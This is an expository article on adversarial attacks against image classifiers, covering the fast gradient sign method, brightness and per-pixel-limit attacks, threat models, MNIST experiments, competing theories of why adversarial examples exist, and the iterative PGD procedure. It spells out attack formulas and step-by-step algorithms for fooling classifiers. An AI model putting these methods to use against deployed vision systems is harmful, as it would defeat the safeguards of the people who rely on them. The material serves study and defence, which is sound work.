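# Gradient-sign and brightness-threshold attacks on image classifiers

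## Images as numbers, and what an attacker may change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as the name of a digit or road sign. It learns from labelled examples and usually labels ordinary pictures correctly. But someone can make it fail by deliberately altering the pixels, often so slightly that the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example.

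Gradient-sign attacks make such pictures by using the classifier's mathematics to compute whether lightening or darkening each pixel would make a mistake more likely, then changing the pixel in that direction. Brightness attacks may lighten or darken the whole picture, alter only the pixels above or below some brightness, or try many versions in which no pixel's brightness has changed by more than a set amount.

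Failures of this kind predate deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces early cases to 1988 and reports that in 2004 researchers found adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to construct such examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep networks for image recognition were vulnerable to them and coined the term "adversarial examples". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked smaller classifiers of handwritten digits and of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared at a conference in 2013.

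### From pixels to a loss

A greyscale image is a grid of pixels, each with one brightness value. Files commonly store the brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Reading the grid row by row turns the image into a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The values in an attacked image must also stay between 0 and 1, so attacks clip their results by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

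The classifier is a function from that list to a score for each class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which a neural network first computes one unrestricted number per class, called a logit. The last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns the class with the largest number. People usually treat these numbers as probabilities, but a classifier that gives a class 0.99 may not be right 99 times in 100.

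The loss is a number that is large when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 when the true label gets 0.9, 0.7 when it gets 0.5, and 4.6 when it gets 0.01. Training adjusts the classifier's internal parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves those parameters alone and changes the picture to raise the loss.

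The input gradient shows the attacker how to change each pixel to raise the loss. It has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel's value increases, with the classifier held fixed. A positive entry means that lightening the pixel raises the loss, and a negative entry means that darkening it does. For small changes, the size of the entry is how much the loss rises per unit of change.

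A toy picture has four pixels, x = (0, 0.5, 1, 0.8). A two-class classifier multiplies them by the weights (−1, 2, 0, −3), adds a constant, and turns the sum into a probability for the true label with the logistic function, the two-class form of softmax. The constant is chosen so that this probability is 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.22. Each entry of the input gradient is −(1 − 0.8) times the pixel's weight, so the gradient is (0.2, −0.4, 0, 0.6). Lightening the fourth pixel raises the loss most. The second pixel must get darker to raise it, and changing the third has no effect. In a deep network, the gradient is computed by backpropagation, which is also used in training, and it varies in a more complicated way from picture to picture.

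### How large is a change?

The perturbation is the attacked image minus the original, pixel by pixel. If the attacker turns the toy picture into (0.1, 0.3, 1, 1), the perturbation is (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2). Three measures of its size dominate the literature. The field loosely calls all three norms, and Carlini and Wagner define them as follows.

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 3.
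- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = √0.09 = 0.3.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, whatever happens to the others. Here it is 0.2.

The gradient predicts that this perturbation adds 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.22 to the loss. The actual increase is 0.34, from 0.22 to 0.56, because the slope steepens along the way. The attack fails even though the loss more than doubles, because the true label still has a probability of 0.57 and the classifier returns it.

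The choice of norm determines which attacks count as small. In an image of 784 pixels, adding 0.1 to every pixel gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L0 norm of 784 (if no value needs clipping). Changing a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in all three norms. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 therefore allows the uniform shift but not the single-pixel change, while an L0 limit of 1 does the opposite. For this reason, Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, argue that an evaluation needs both limits. They distrust the L2 norm on its own because a change with a modest L2 norm, concentrated in a few places, can make an image unrecognisable to people, and they construct an example.

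An attacker's budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. The value of ε depends on the pixel scale, so a change of 10 on a scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Given a norm, an attacker can pose the problem in two ways. The first is to fix the budget ε and look for the picture within it that has the highest loss, as gradient-sign attacks do. The second is to choose a wrong label and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it, as Szegedy and colleagues originally did. According to Carlini and Wagner, that method minimises a constant times the squared L2 distance, plus a loss that is low when the classifier returns the chosen label, and repeats the calculation with different constants to make the distance as small as possible. Results for the first kind of attack give the number of pictures misclassified at ε, while results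 for the second give an average distance. Converting between the two requires further experiments.

A small norm is only a proxy for the real requirement, that the picture still shows the same thing. Tilting a digit by a few degrees does not change which digit a reader sees, but it may turn pixels along the edges of its strokes from black to white, which breaks any small L-infinity limit. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call norm limits a highly limited description of real threats, but still defend them as precise enough to test. They also think a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. The converse does not hold, since a classifier that survives a norm-bounded attack may well misclassify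 a rotated image.

### Goal, knowledge and permitted change

A threat model, a term from computer security, is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues argue that every proposed defence should come with one, because a claim of robustness without it is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. Biggio and colleagues point out that if an image only just crosses the classifier's boundary, the defender can undo the attack by moving the boundary slightly. Their attacker therefore pushes the score as far as the budget allows.

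Attackers vary in how much they know about the classifier, and the terms for this are inconsistent. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore compute the input gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the parameters are hidden. NIST divides black-box attacks that send images to the classifier by what the classifier returns.

If the classifier returns its scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time slightly and recording how the score changes. The simplest version of this takes 785 queries per gradient for a 784-pixel picture, including one for the unaltered picture. If the classifier returns only the final label, most small changes have no visible effect. Attacks in this setting often start from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and move along the boundary towards the original.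 NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker can also avoid using the target until the final step by training a substitute model, computing an adversarial example on it, and submitting the result to the target. This works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that classifiers with different architectures or different training data often misclassify the same altered image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* established this effect, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) lists it among the earlier paper's main findings.

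Perturbations are less effective when transferred to a network other than the one they were computed on, but they can still cause many errors. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, using a one-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 16/256 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception v4's error rate was 60.2% when the perturbations were computed on Inception v4 itself, and 39.2% when they were computed on its predecessor, Inception v3.

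An attack can work even with a poor substitute. In a study of PDF files, Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 samples, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and used the target's outputs as labels. The resulting attacks evaded the target almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge of it.

"Black-box" covers different situations, so a reader has to check which one a paper means. Tramèr and colleagues formally distinguish an interactive attacker, who queries the target and gets labels back, from a non-interactive one, who sends no queries but knows the target's architecture and training procedure. NIST would call the latter kind of knowledge "gray-box", its term for everything between white-box and black-box. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" category for an attacker with no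 knowledge of the model and no direct access to it.

The attacks on images sort themselves along this scale:

- A gradient-sign attack needs input gradients. It is a white-box attack, or a transfer attack when the gradients come from a substitute.
- A fixed brightness shift, say 0.2 added to every pixel, needs nothing from the classifier and fits the no-box category. The same goes for a fixed rule that alters every pixel above a certain brightness, since the attacker can read the brightness off the picture. An attacker who tries twenty shifts and keeps the one that works has moved up a category, because finding out which one works takes queries.
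- A search within a per-pixel limit needs queries. In the version by Kotyan and Vargas the classifier has to return its confidence in the correct class, and the search tries to lower it.

Researchers mostly test defences against the white-box attacker, although few real attackers know as much about the system. The reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to classifiers. A defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and queries do not reveal it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each picture meet these conditions, but the design of the defence does not, so an evaluation should assume that the attacker knows it.

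The budget is the main limit on what the attacker may change. Two other conditions usually go unstated. The attacker acts after training, so cannot tamper with the training data, and sets pixel values directly, with no camera or printer in between to blur the result.

### The MNIST digits

Much of the early evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture is 28 pixels by 28, so it is a list of 784 numbers, and it belongs to one of ten classes, the digits 0 to 9. The background is 0 and full ink is 1, so the digits usually appear white on black on a screen.

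An experiment by Biggio and colleagues on these pictures illustrates a complete threat model. A linear classifier was trained on 100 samples to tell 3s from 7s. The attacker had full knowledge and aimed to have a 3 labelled as a 7. The sum of all changes (the L1 norm) could not exceed 5,000 grey levels on the scale from 0 to 255, which is about as much as turning 20 pixels from black to white. The attack followed the gradient for 500 steps of 10 grey levels each. It succeeded, and the final picture bore only a weak resemblance to a 7, so a picture did not have to look like a 7 to be labelled as one. When the experimenters added a term that rewarded similarity to real 7s, the score moved more slowly and the picture became a blend of the two digits. However, a linear classifier with 100 training samples is easy to fool, and the experiment, which Biggio and colleagues call a toy example, gives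 little indication of how large a change would be needed to fool a good network.

MNIST pictures also have an unusual distribution of brightness. Tramèr and colleagues report that in an average image over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or exactly 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Of the 784 pixels, at least 627 are therefore fully black or fully white, and about 47 are clearly grey. The remaining pixels, at most about 110, are close to black or close to white.

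Arguments about defences and brightness attacks on MNIST depend on these figures. A pixel at 0 can only get lighter and a pixel at 1 can only get darker, so for four pixels in five, clipping cancels any change that would push the value out of range. A rule that alters all pixels brighter than some value picks out nearly the same pixels whether the value is 0.3 or 0.7. Binarisation, which replaces every pixel with 0 or 1, erases most small perturbations but discards very little of the picture. None of this applies to photographs, which contain many intermediate greys, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that results on MNIST do not always carry over to harder tasks.

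### Three meanings of "threshold"

The word "threshold" turns up in this literature for three unrelated quantities.

Kotyan and Vargas use it for the limit on the perturbation, which they write *th*. Their "Threshold Attack" is a search in which no pixel may change by more than *th*, so that *th* is an L-infinity budget, and "per-pixel limit" is the plainer name. (In their companion attack on a few pixels, the same symbol counts how many pixels may change.)

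A threshold can also be a brightness value that selects which pixels to change. For example, an attack may alter only pixels with a brightness of 0.5 or higher. The threshold then determines where the changes go but doesn't limit their size.

A threshold can also be a cut-off inside the classifier or its defence. The two-class classifiers of Biggio and colleagues compute a continuous score and return one label if it is below zero and the other otherwise. Binarisation instead applies a cut-off to each pixel of the input.

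The value 0.3 can serve in all three roles, with different consequences for a pixel of brightness 0.6. As a per-pixel limit, it lets the attacker change that pixel to any value between 0.3 and 0.9. As a selecting brightness, it marks the pixel for alteration if the attack targets pixels brighter than 0.3. As a binarisation cut-off, it turns the pixel into a 1 before the classifier receives it, so an attacker who wants a 0 must bring the pixel below 0.3.

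## One step along the sign of the gradient

In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs only one gradient calculation per picture. Their paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, also gave a theory of why such a crude method works. Nobody disputes the few lines of algebra behind the method, but researchers have proposed competing theories of why it works since at least 2016.

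### Deriving the method

The attacker has a picture x with true label y and wants the perturbation δ that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, while no pixel moves by more than ε. For a deep network no formula gives the answer, because the loss bends in complicated ways as the pixels change. FGSM replaces the loss by its linear approximation around x:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

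Here g is the input gradient. The attacker cannot change the first term on the right, so the task is to maximise the sum that follows it. An L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so each product can be maximised on its own. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the budget allows, and it then contributes ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every pixel gives

δ = ε · sign(g)

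where the sign is +1, −1 or (for a gradient entry of exactly zero) 0. The predicted gain in loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

A pixel with a tiny gradient entry therefore changes by as much as one with a large entry. Changing it less would not reduce the perturbation's L-infinity norm, which is the size of the largest change to any pixel.

Under an L2 budget, changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others, so the attacker should make the largest changes where the gradient is steepest. The best perturbation is δ = εg/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length ε, with a predicted gain of ε‖g‖₂. The toy picture of the previous section had the gradient (0.2, −0.4, 0, 0.6). At ε = 0.1 the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1), which has a Euclidean length of 0.173 and a predicted gain of 0.120. An L2 step of the same length is (0.046, −0.093, 0, 0.139).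 Its predicted gain is slightly larger, 0.130, because it moves the fourth pixel further than the L-infinity budget permits. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, use the L2 step on the grounds that people notice both how many pixels have changed and how far each one has moved.

With the usual clipping to the valid range, the full attack is

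x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(g), 0, 1)

With an L-infinity budget, the argument still holds after this clipping, because each pixel moves as far in the useful direction as its limits allow. The predicted gain shrinks by the amount the clipped part of the step would have contributed. Clipping an L2 step, however, leaves part of the budget unused when other pixels could have used it.

For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t, computes the gradient of the loss as if t were the true label, and steps the other way to make that loss small:

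x′ = clip(x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), 0, 1)

With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks usually coincide, since leaving one class means entering the other. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a single gradient step towards a chosen class on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started from random noise, which had no correct label. Averaged over the classes, the step succeeded 75.3% of the time. It always worked for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes.

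### A four-pixel example

Take a linear classifier with weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4) and a bias of 0.4, which is a constant added to the weighted sum. A positive score means the right class. For the picture (0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6) the score is

0.10 − 0.21 + 0.08 − 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.13

and the classifier is right. The loss rises as the score falls, so the gradient of the loss has the opposite sign to each weight. With ε = 0.1 the attack works out as follows.

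| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Sign of loss gradient | Attacked value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | − | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | + | 0.8 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | − | 0.3 | −0.02 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | + | 0.7 | −0.04 |

The score falls by 0.14, which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights (0.1 × 1.4). This takes it from 0.13 to −0.01, so the label flips. Any ε above 0.13/1.4, or about 0.093, would have flipped it.

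There are sixteen ways to move four pixels up or down by 0.1, and only this one flips the label. The next best, which moves the third pixel the wrong way, leaves the score at 0.03. An L2 step with ε = 0.1 also fails to flip the label, because it lowers the score by only 0.073, to 0.057.

### Where the step is exact and where it is a guess

For this classifier, no perturbation within the budget does more damage than the FGSM perturbation. The same is true of logistic regression, the kind of classifier behind the earlier toy picture. Its loss always rises when the score of the true class falls, and that score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the gradient of the loss is a negative multiple of the weights at every point. The size of the multiple varies from picture to picture, but the signs of the gradient do not, so the signs computed at the start of the step remain correct throughout it.

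The perturbation is exact, but the predicted gain in loss is an estimate, as it was for the toy picture. In the four-pixel example, the predicted gain is 0.065 and the true gain is 0.068.

A single step along the sign of the gradient is not exact for a softmax classifier with ten classes, even one with no hidden layers. The classifier's gradient combines the weights of all ten classes in proportions that depend on the current probabilities. These proportions shift as the picture changes, so some entries of the gradient may change sign before the step is over.

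Many deep networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on their input when it is positive and return 0 otherwise. The gradient jumps each time one of them switches on or off, which is another reason its signs can change. Suppose a network's score for a single pixel x is |x − 0.45| − 0.02, which two ReLUs can produce. At x = 0.5 the score is 0.03 and the label is right. The gradient there is positive, so the attacker darkens the pixel. A step of 0.05 takes it to 0.45, where the score is −0.02 and the attack succeeds. A step of 0.25 takes it to 0.25, where the score is 0.18, which favors the right label more strongly than before the attack. A larger budget can therefore make a one-step attack worse, although it can never make the best attack worse. Iterated attacks address this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

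### The linear explanation

Before 2014, the usual guess was that deep networks fail because they are extremely nonlinear. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every number even though a randomly chosen number is almost never rational. Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, in five steps.

1. A classifier ought to ignore changes too small to carry information. An image file with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than about 1/255 of the range. If the classes are well separated and no pixel changes by more than that, the label should stay the same.
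2. A linear classifier adds up contributions. The score of the attacked picture is the original score, w·x, plus the effect of the perturbation, w·δ.
3. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can make every contribution push the same way. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the score moves by εmn.
4. The budget ε does not grow with the number of pixels, but εmn does. Given enough pixels, many changes that are each negligible add up to a large one.
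5. Deep networks behave almost linearly. Their designers choose units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and they tune other kinds of unit to stay in the range where they respond most linearly. A step that defeats a linear classifier should therefore defeat a deep one too.

The fourth step matters most. If the average size of a weight is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the attack shifts the score by 0.004 with four pixels and by 0.78 with 784. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, the typical effect of random changes grows with the square root of n and is 0.028 at 784 pixels, 28 times smaller than the attack's. This is why a classifier may handle noise well and still fail against an FGSM perturbation that is no larger.

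The theory makes predictions that the rational-numbers picture does not. Misclassified inputs should fill broad regions, so that any large enough perturbation in roughly the right direction works. A linear attack that takes little compute should be effective against deep networks. Different networks should share mistakes, since each resembles the linear classifier that training on the same data would produce.

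### The 2014 results on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on the MNIST test digits with ε = 0.25. A shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked pictures and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units return the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average probability of 97.6% on its mistakes. On the simpler task of telling 3s from 7s, their logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of clean pictures and 99% of attacked ones.

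These figures come from small, undefended models of their time, so they are weak evidence of how a network trained to resist attack would do. The budget of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels out of 255, which anyone can see, whereas the first step of the argument concerns changes below the precision of the file. The paper justifies this budget on the grounds that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate changes that leave the two distinguishable, and that people read the attacked digits without difficulty. Its example of an invisible change is a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, misclassified at ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. The MNIST results are good evidence for the fifth step, that a linear attack works on nonlinear networks, but they do not show that invisible changes add up.

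Other experiments in the paper test the theory more directly. In one, a picture of a 4 was perturbed along the FGSM direction with varying ε. The scores of the ten classes were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. This suggests that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than scattered pockets. Another experiment tested whether adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, which would average out across several networks. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of pictures perturbed to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those perturbed to fool only one member.

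To test the claim about shared mistakes, they attacked a maxout network and passed the pictures to a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near stored reference points and is far from linear. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified a picture, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The theory predicts a difference in this direction. But 54.3% is well above chance among nine wrong digits, and the paper concedes that its hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

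The RBF network was also the only model that had low confidence in its mistakes. FGSM raised its error rate to 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean pictures. This supports linearity as a cause of *confident* errors. The support for linearity as a cause of errors in general is weaker, since the nonlinear model still got more than half of the pictures wrong.

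### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin object to the fourth step. They point out that the effect of the perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original score, as long as the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The ratio between the two stays constant, so extra pixels give the attacker no advantage.

They checked this on 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the training examples. They used ordinary 28 by 28 digits and digits enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little noise added to both. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small digits and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly over the picture, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large digits have more than fifty times as many pixels.

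They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every picture is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person could not tell the class of that picture either.

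Both experiments show a gap in the linear argument, which assumes that the clean score grows more slowly than the number of pixels. This assumption fails when the new pixels repeat information already in the old ones, as in an enlarged digit or a uniformly white half. It may well hold in data where most pixels carry little information about the class, but the number of pixels alone is not enough to determine which case applies.

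Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by the position of the boundary rather than by dimension. Real pictures vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the classes well and still tilt along a direction in which the data barely vary. The tilt changes almost none of the labels, because hardly any pictures extend far in that direction, but it brings the boundary close to all of the pictures. In one of their calculations, the variance in the direction of the tilt is a millionth of that in the informative direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of the data, but it shrinks the distance from a typical picture to the boundary about sixfold, since that distance is proportional to the cosine of the angle.

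If this account is right, a classifier should be more vulnerable the more it overfits its training data, because fitting the last few awkward examples makes the boundary lean. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages such fitting, should therefore help. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation and measured the angle between each one and a classifier that compares a picture with the average 3 and the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees at the strongest regularisation and 83 at the weakest, and test error was lowest at a level in between. Smaller perturbations were enough to fool the weakly regularised classifiers, and these looked like random noise, as they do for ImageNet networks. The perturbations that fooled the well-regularised classifiers were visible and resembled an average 3 minus an average 7.

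Strong evidence shows that two linear classifiers with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how easily small perturbations change their labels. But regularisation did not always make them robust. After a standard rescaling that gives every direction in the data the same variance, a regularised classifier with a test error of 1.5% still changed its labels under perturbations of the order of 10⁻¹⁸. The extension to deep networks was a hypothesis, and Tanay and Griffin said that they did not know how to regularise such networks effectively. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, later conjectured that training on attacked images works by removing the tilt of the decision boundary. Their supporting experiment used two clusters of points in a plane.

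### Features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) predicts that perturbations contain information useful for classifying new pictures, which they should not if they exploit overfitting. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. For a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, a feature f (scaled to mean 0 and variance 1) is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each picture. A feature that is useful but not robust is called a non-robust feature. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so networks learn both kinds, and an attacker needs to flip only the non-robust ones.

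In the main experiment, the experimenters used an iterated attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 to alter CIFAR-10 photographs so that a network assigned each one a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each photograph with that wrong class, so a barely altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. To a person, every training label looks like a mistake. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing that helped it classify the test photographs.

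With the wrong classes chosen at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of the real test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a harder version, each class was always relabelled as the next one in the list, so the visible content of the pictures consistently indicated the wrong answer. The network still labelled 43.7% correctly. On nine groups of ImageNet classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random relabelling and 64.4% with the fixed relabelling.

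In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took the opposite approach. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a robust network, then trained a new network normally on them. It was 85.4% accurate on clean photographs and 21.9% accurate under attack at the same budget. A network trained normally on the original pictures scored zero under that attack. The weakness therefore lies partly in the data, and the shape of the network alone cannot fully explain it.

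This is the hardest evidence to explain with the overfitting version of boundary tilting, because a quirk of one training run should not help a newly trained network classify new images. It also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues also object to the linear explanation because some adversarial examples violate the network's local linearity and less linear networks have not proved more robust. They grant that the success of FGSM gives the linear view some support.

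They acknowledge limits to the finding. Some of the 63.3% may come from traces of visible features that the attack leaves correlated with the new labels. That objection does not apply to the 43.7%, because the visible features there are misleading. More seriously, their colleague Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing. Non-robust features are therefore only one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the remaining cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. None of these experiments used MNIST or a one-step attack, so it is unknown how much of the maxout network's 89.4% error comes from features and how much from bugs.

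### Theories of 2025 and 2026

A newer explanation is based on superposition. Researchers who study how networks represent information think that a layer with n neurons often stores many more than n concepts by giving each its own direction, called a feature, and letting the directions overlap. The overlaps seldom cause problems because few concepts are present at any one time. But an attacker can slightly activate many directions that overlap with a target direction, so that their small effects on it add up. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, but adds up the effects of pixels instead of internal directions.

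Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often the features appeared in the data, since rarer features cause more of it. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability to a one-step L2 attack rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the features settle into opposed pairs. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard ImageNet network, they could test only whether training for robustness reduces superposition, and only indirectly. They found that the internal activity of more robust versions was easier to break down into a small number of separate features.

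They found that FGSM's single step increased the number of active features in ResNet18's first layer by about 30%, but by only 2% in the last layer. An iterated attack increased the number in the last layer 2.8 times. This fits the idea that a single linear step becomes less effective as the signal passes through many nonlinear layers.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause, but they acknowledge that they cannot measure how much it contributes in real networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which covers toy models and vision transformers, claims only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability and leaves open whether it is necessary. This account need not conflict with that of Ilyas and colleagues, because a new network trained on perturbations that work through overlapping but useful directions would also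 learn something about real pictures.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also appeal to high dimension, but in a different form. They measure how many independent directions are spanned by the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 0.9. A CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, and real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions, depending on the measure. For a standard network with 94.8% accuracy, the set of confident inputs extended in about 3,060 directions. A set that large nearly fills the space, so any picture is close to an input that the network confidently classifies as, for example, a cat.

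One objection to older arguments based on dimension was that the number of pixels cannot be decisive, because some networks are reasonably robust on the same pictures. This version avoids the objection because the dimension it uses depends on the network. It predicts that more robust networks have smaller sets and that random inputs lie further from those sets. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns across 18 networks. The most robust network's set still had about 250 dimensions, far more than the 10 of real photographs by the same measure.

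The correlation is clear, but it does not establish the direction of causation. The method of measurement also weakens the test. To sample a set, the experimenters started from random noise, which varies in every direction, and followed the gradient until the network was confident. If a network becomes confident after only a few steps, the end points are still mostly noise and will look high-dimensional for that reason alone. The dimension and the distance may therefore both reflect the same fact, that a few steps along the gradient can change a standard network's output to almost anything.

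## Many small steps within a fixed budget

In FGSM, ε is both the length of the single step and the budget, which limits how far a pixel may end up from its original value. An attack with several steps has a separate step size, α, which is the distance each pixel moves in one iteration. The total change is still limited by ε. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.3, a single step is hard to see, but the final image may differ from the original by up to 30% of the brightness range at every pixel, so mistaking α for ε would greatly understate the possible change.

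### The basic iterative method and PGD

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended FGSM to many steps and called the result the basic iterative method. They tested whether adversarial images would still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone, and many did. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the method works as follows.

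1. **Start.** Take the original picture x as the current image.
2. **Gradient.** Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image, using the true label.
3. **Sign.** Take the sign of each entry, as in FGSM.
4. **Step.** Add α times the sign to each pixel.
5. **Projection.** If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest value that is not.
6. **Clipping.** Clip the pixels to the valid range.
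7. **Stopping.** Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

The projection limits the distance from the original picture. If it limited the distance from the previous picture instead, the budget would apply to each step separately, and the total change could grow without limit. Under an L-infinity budget, steps 5 and 6 each confine a pixel to an interval, so their order makes no difference.

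In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the same update but usually start from a random point within the budget. They call the attack projected gradient descent (PGD), after a standard method for optimising a function under constraints. It is called "descent" because the attack increases the loss by descending on its negative. By this definition the basic iterative method is PGD started from the original picture, and some writers use "PGD" for both. Under an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient rescaled to length α, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

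The stopping rule also varies. An experimenter who only wants to count errors can stop as soon as the label is wrong, while an attacker who wants a confident error keeps taking steps. An attack that always uses all its steps may return its last image or the best one it found, and these can differ.

Kurakin and colleagues also describe a targeted version for ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The targeted version picks the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original picture and steps towards it, as targeted FGSM does.

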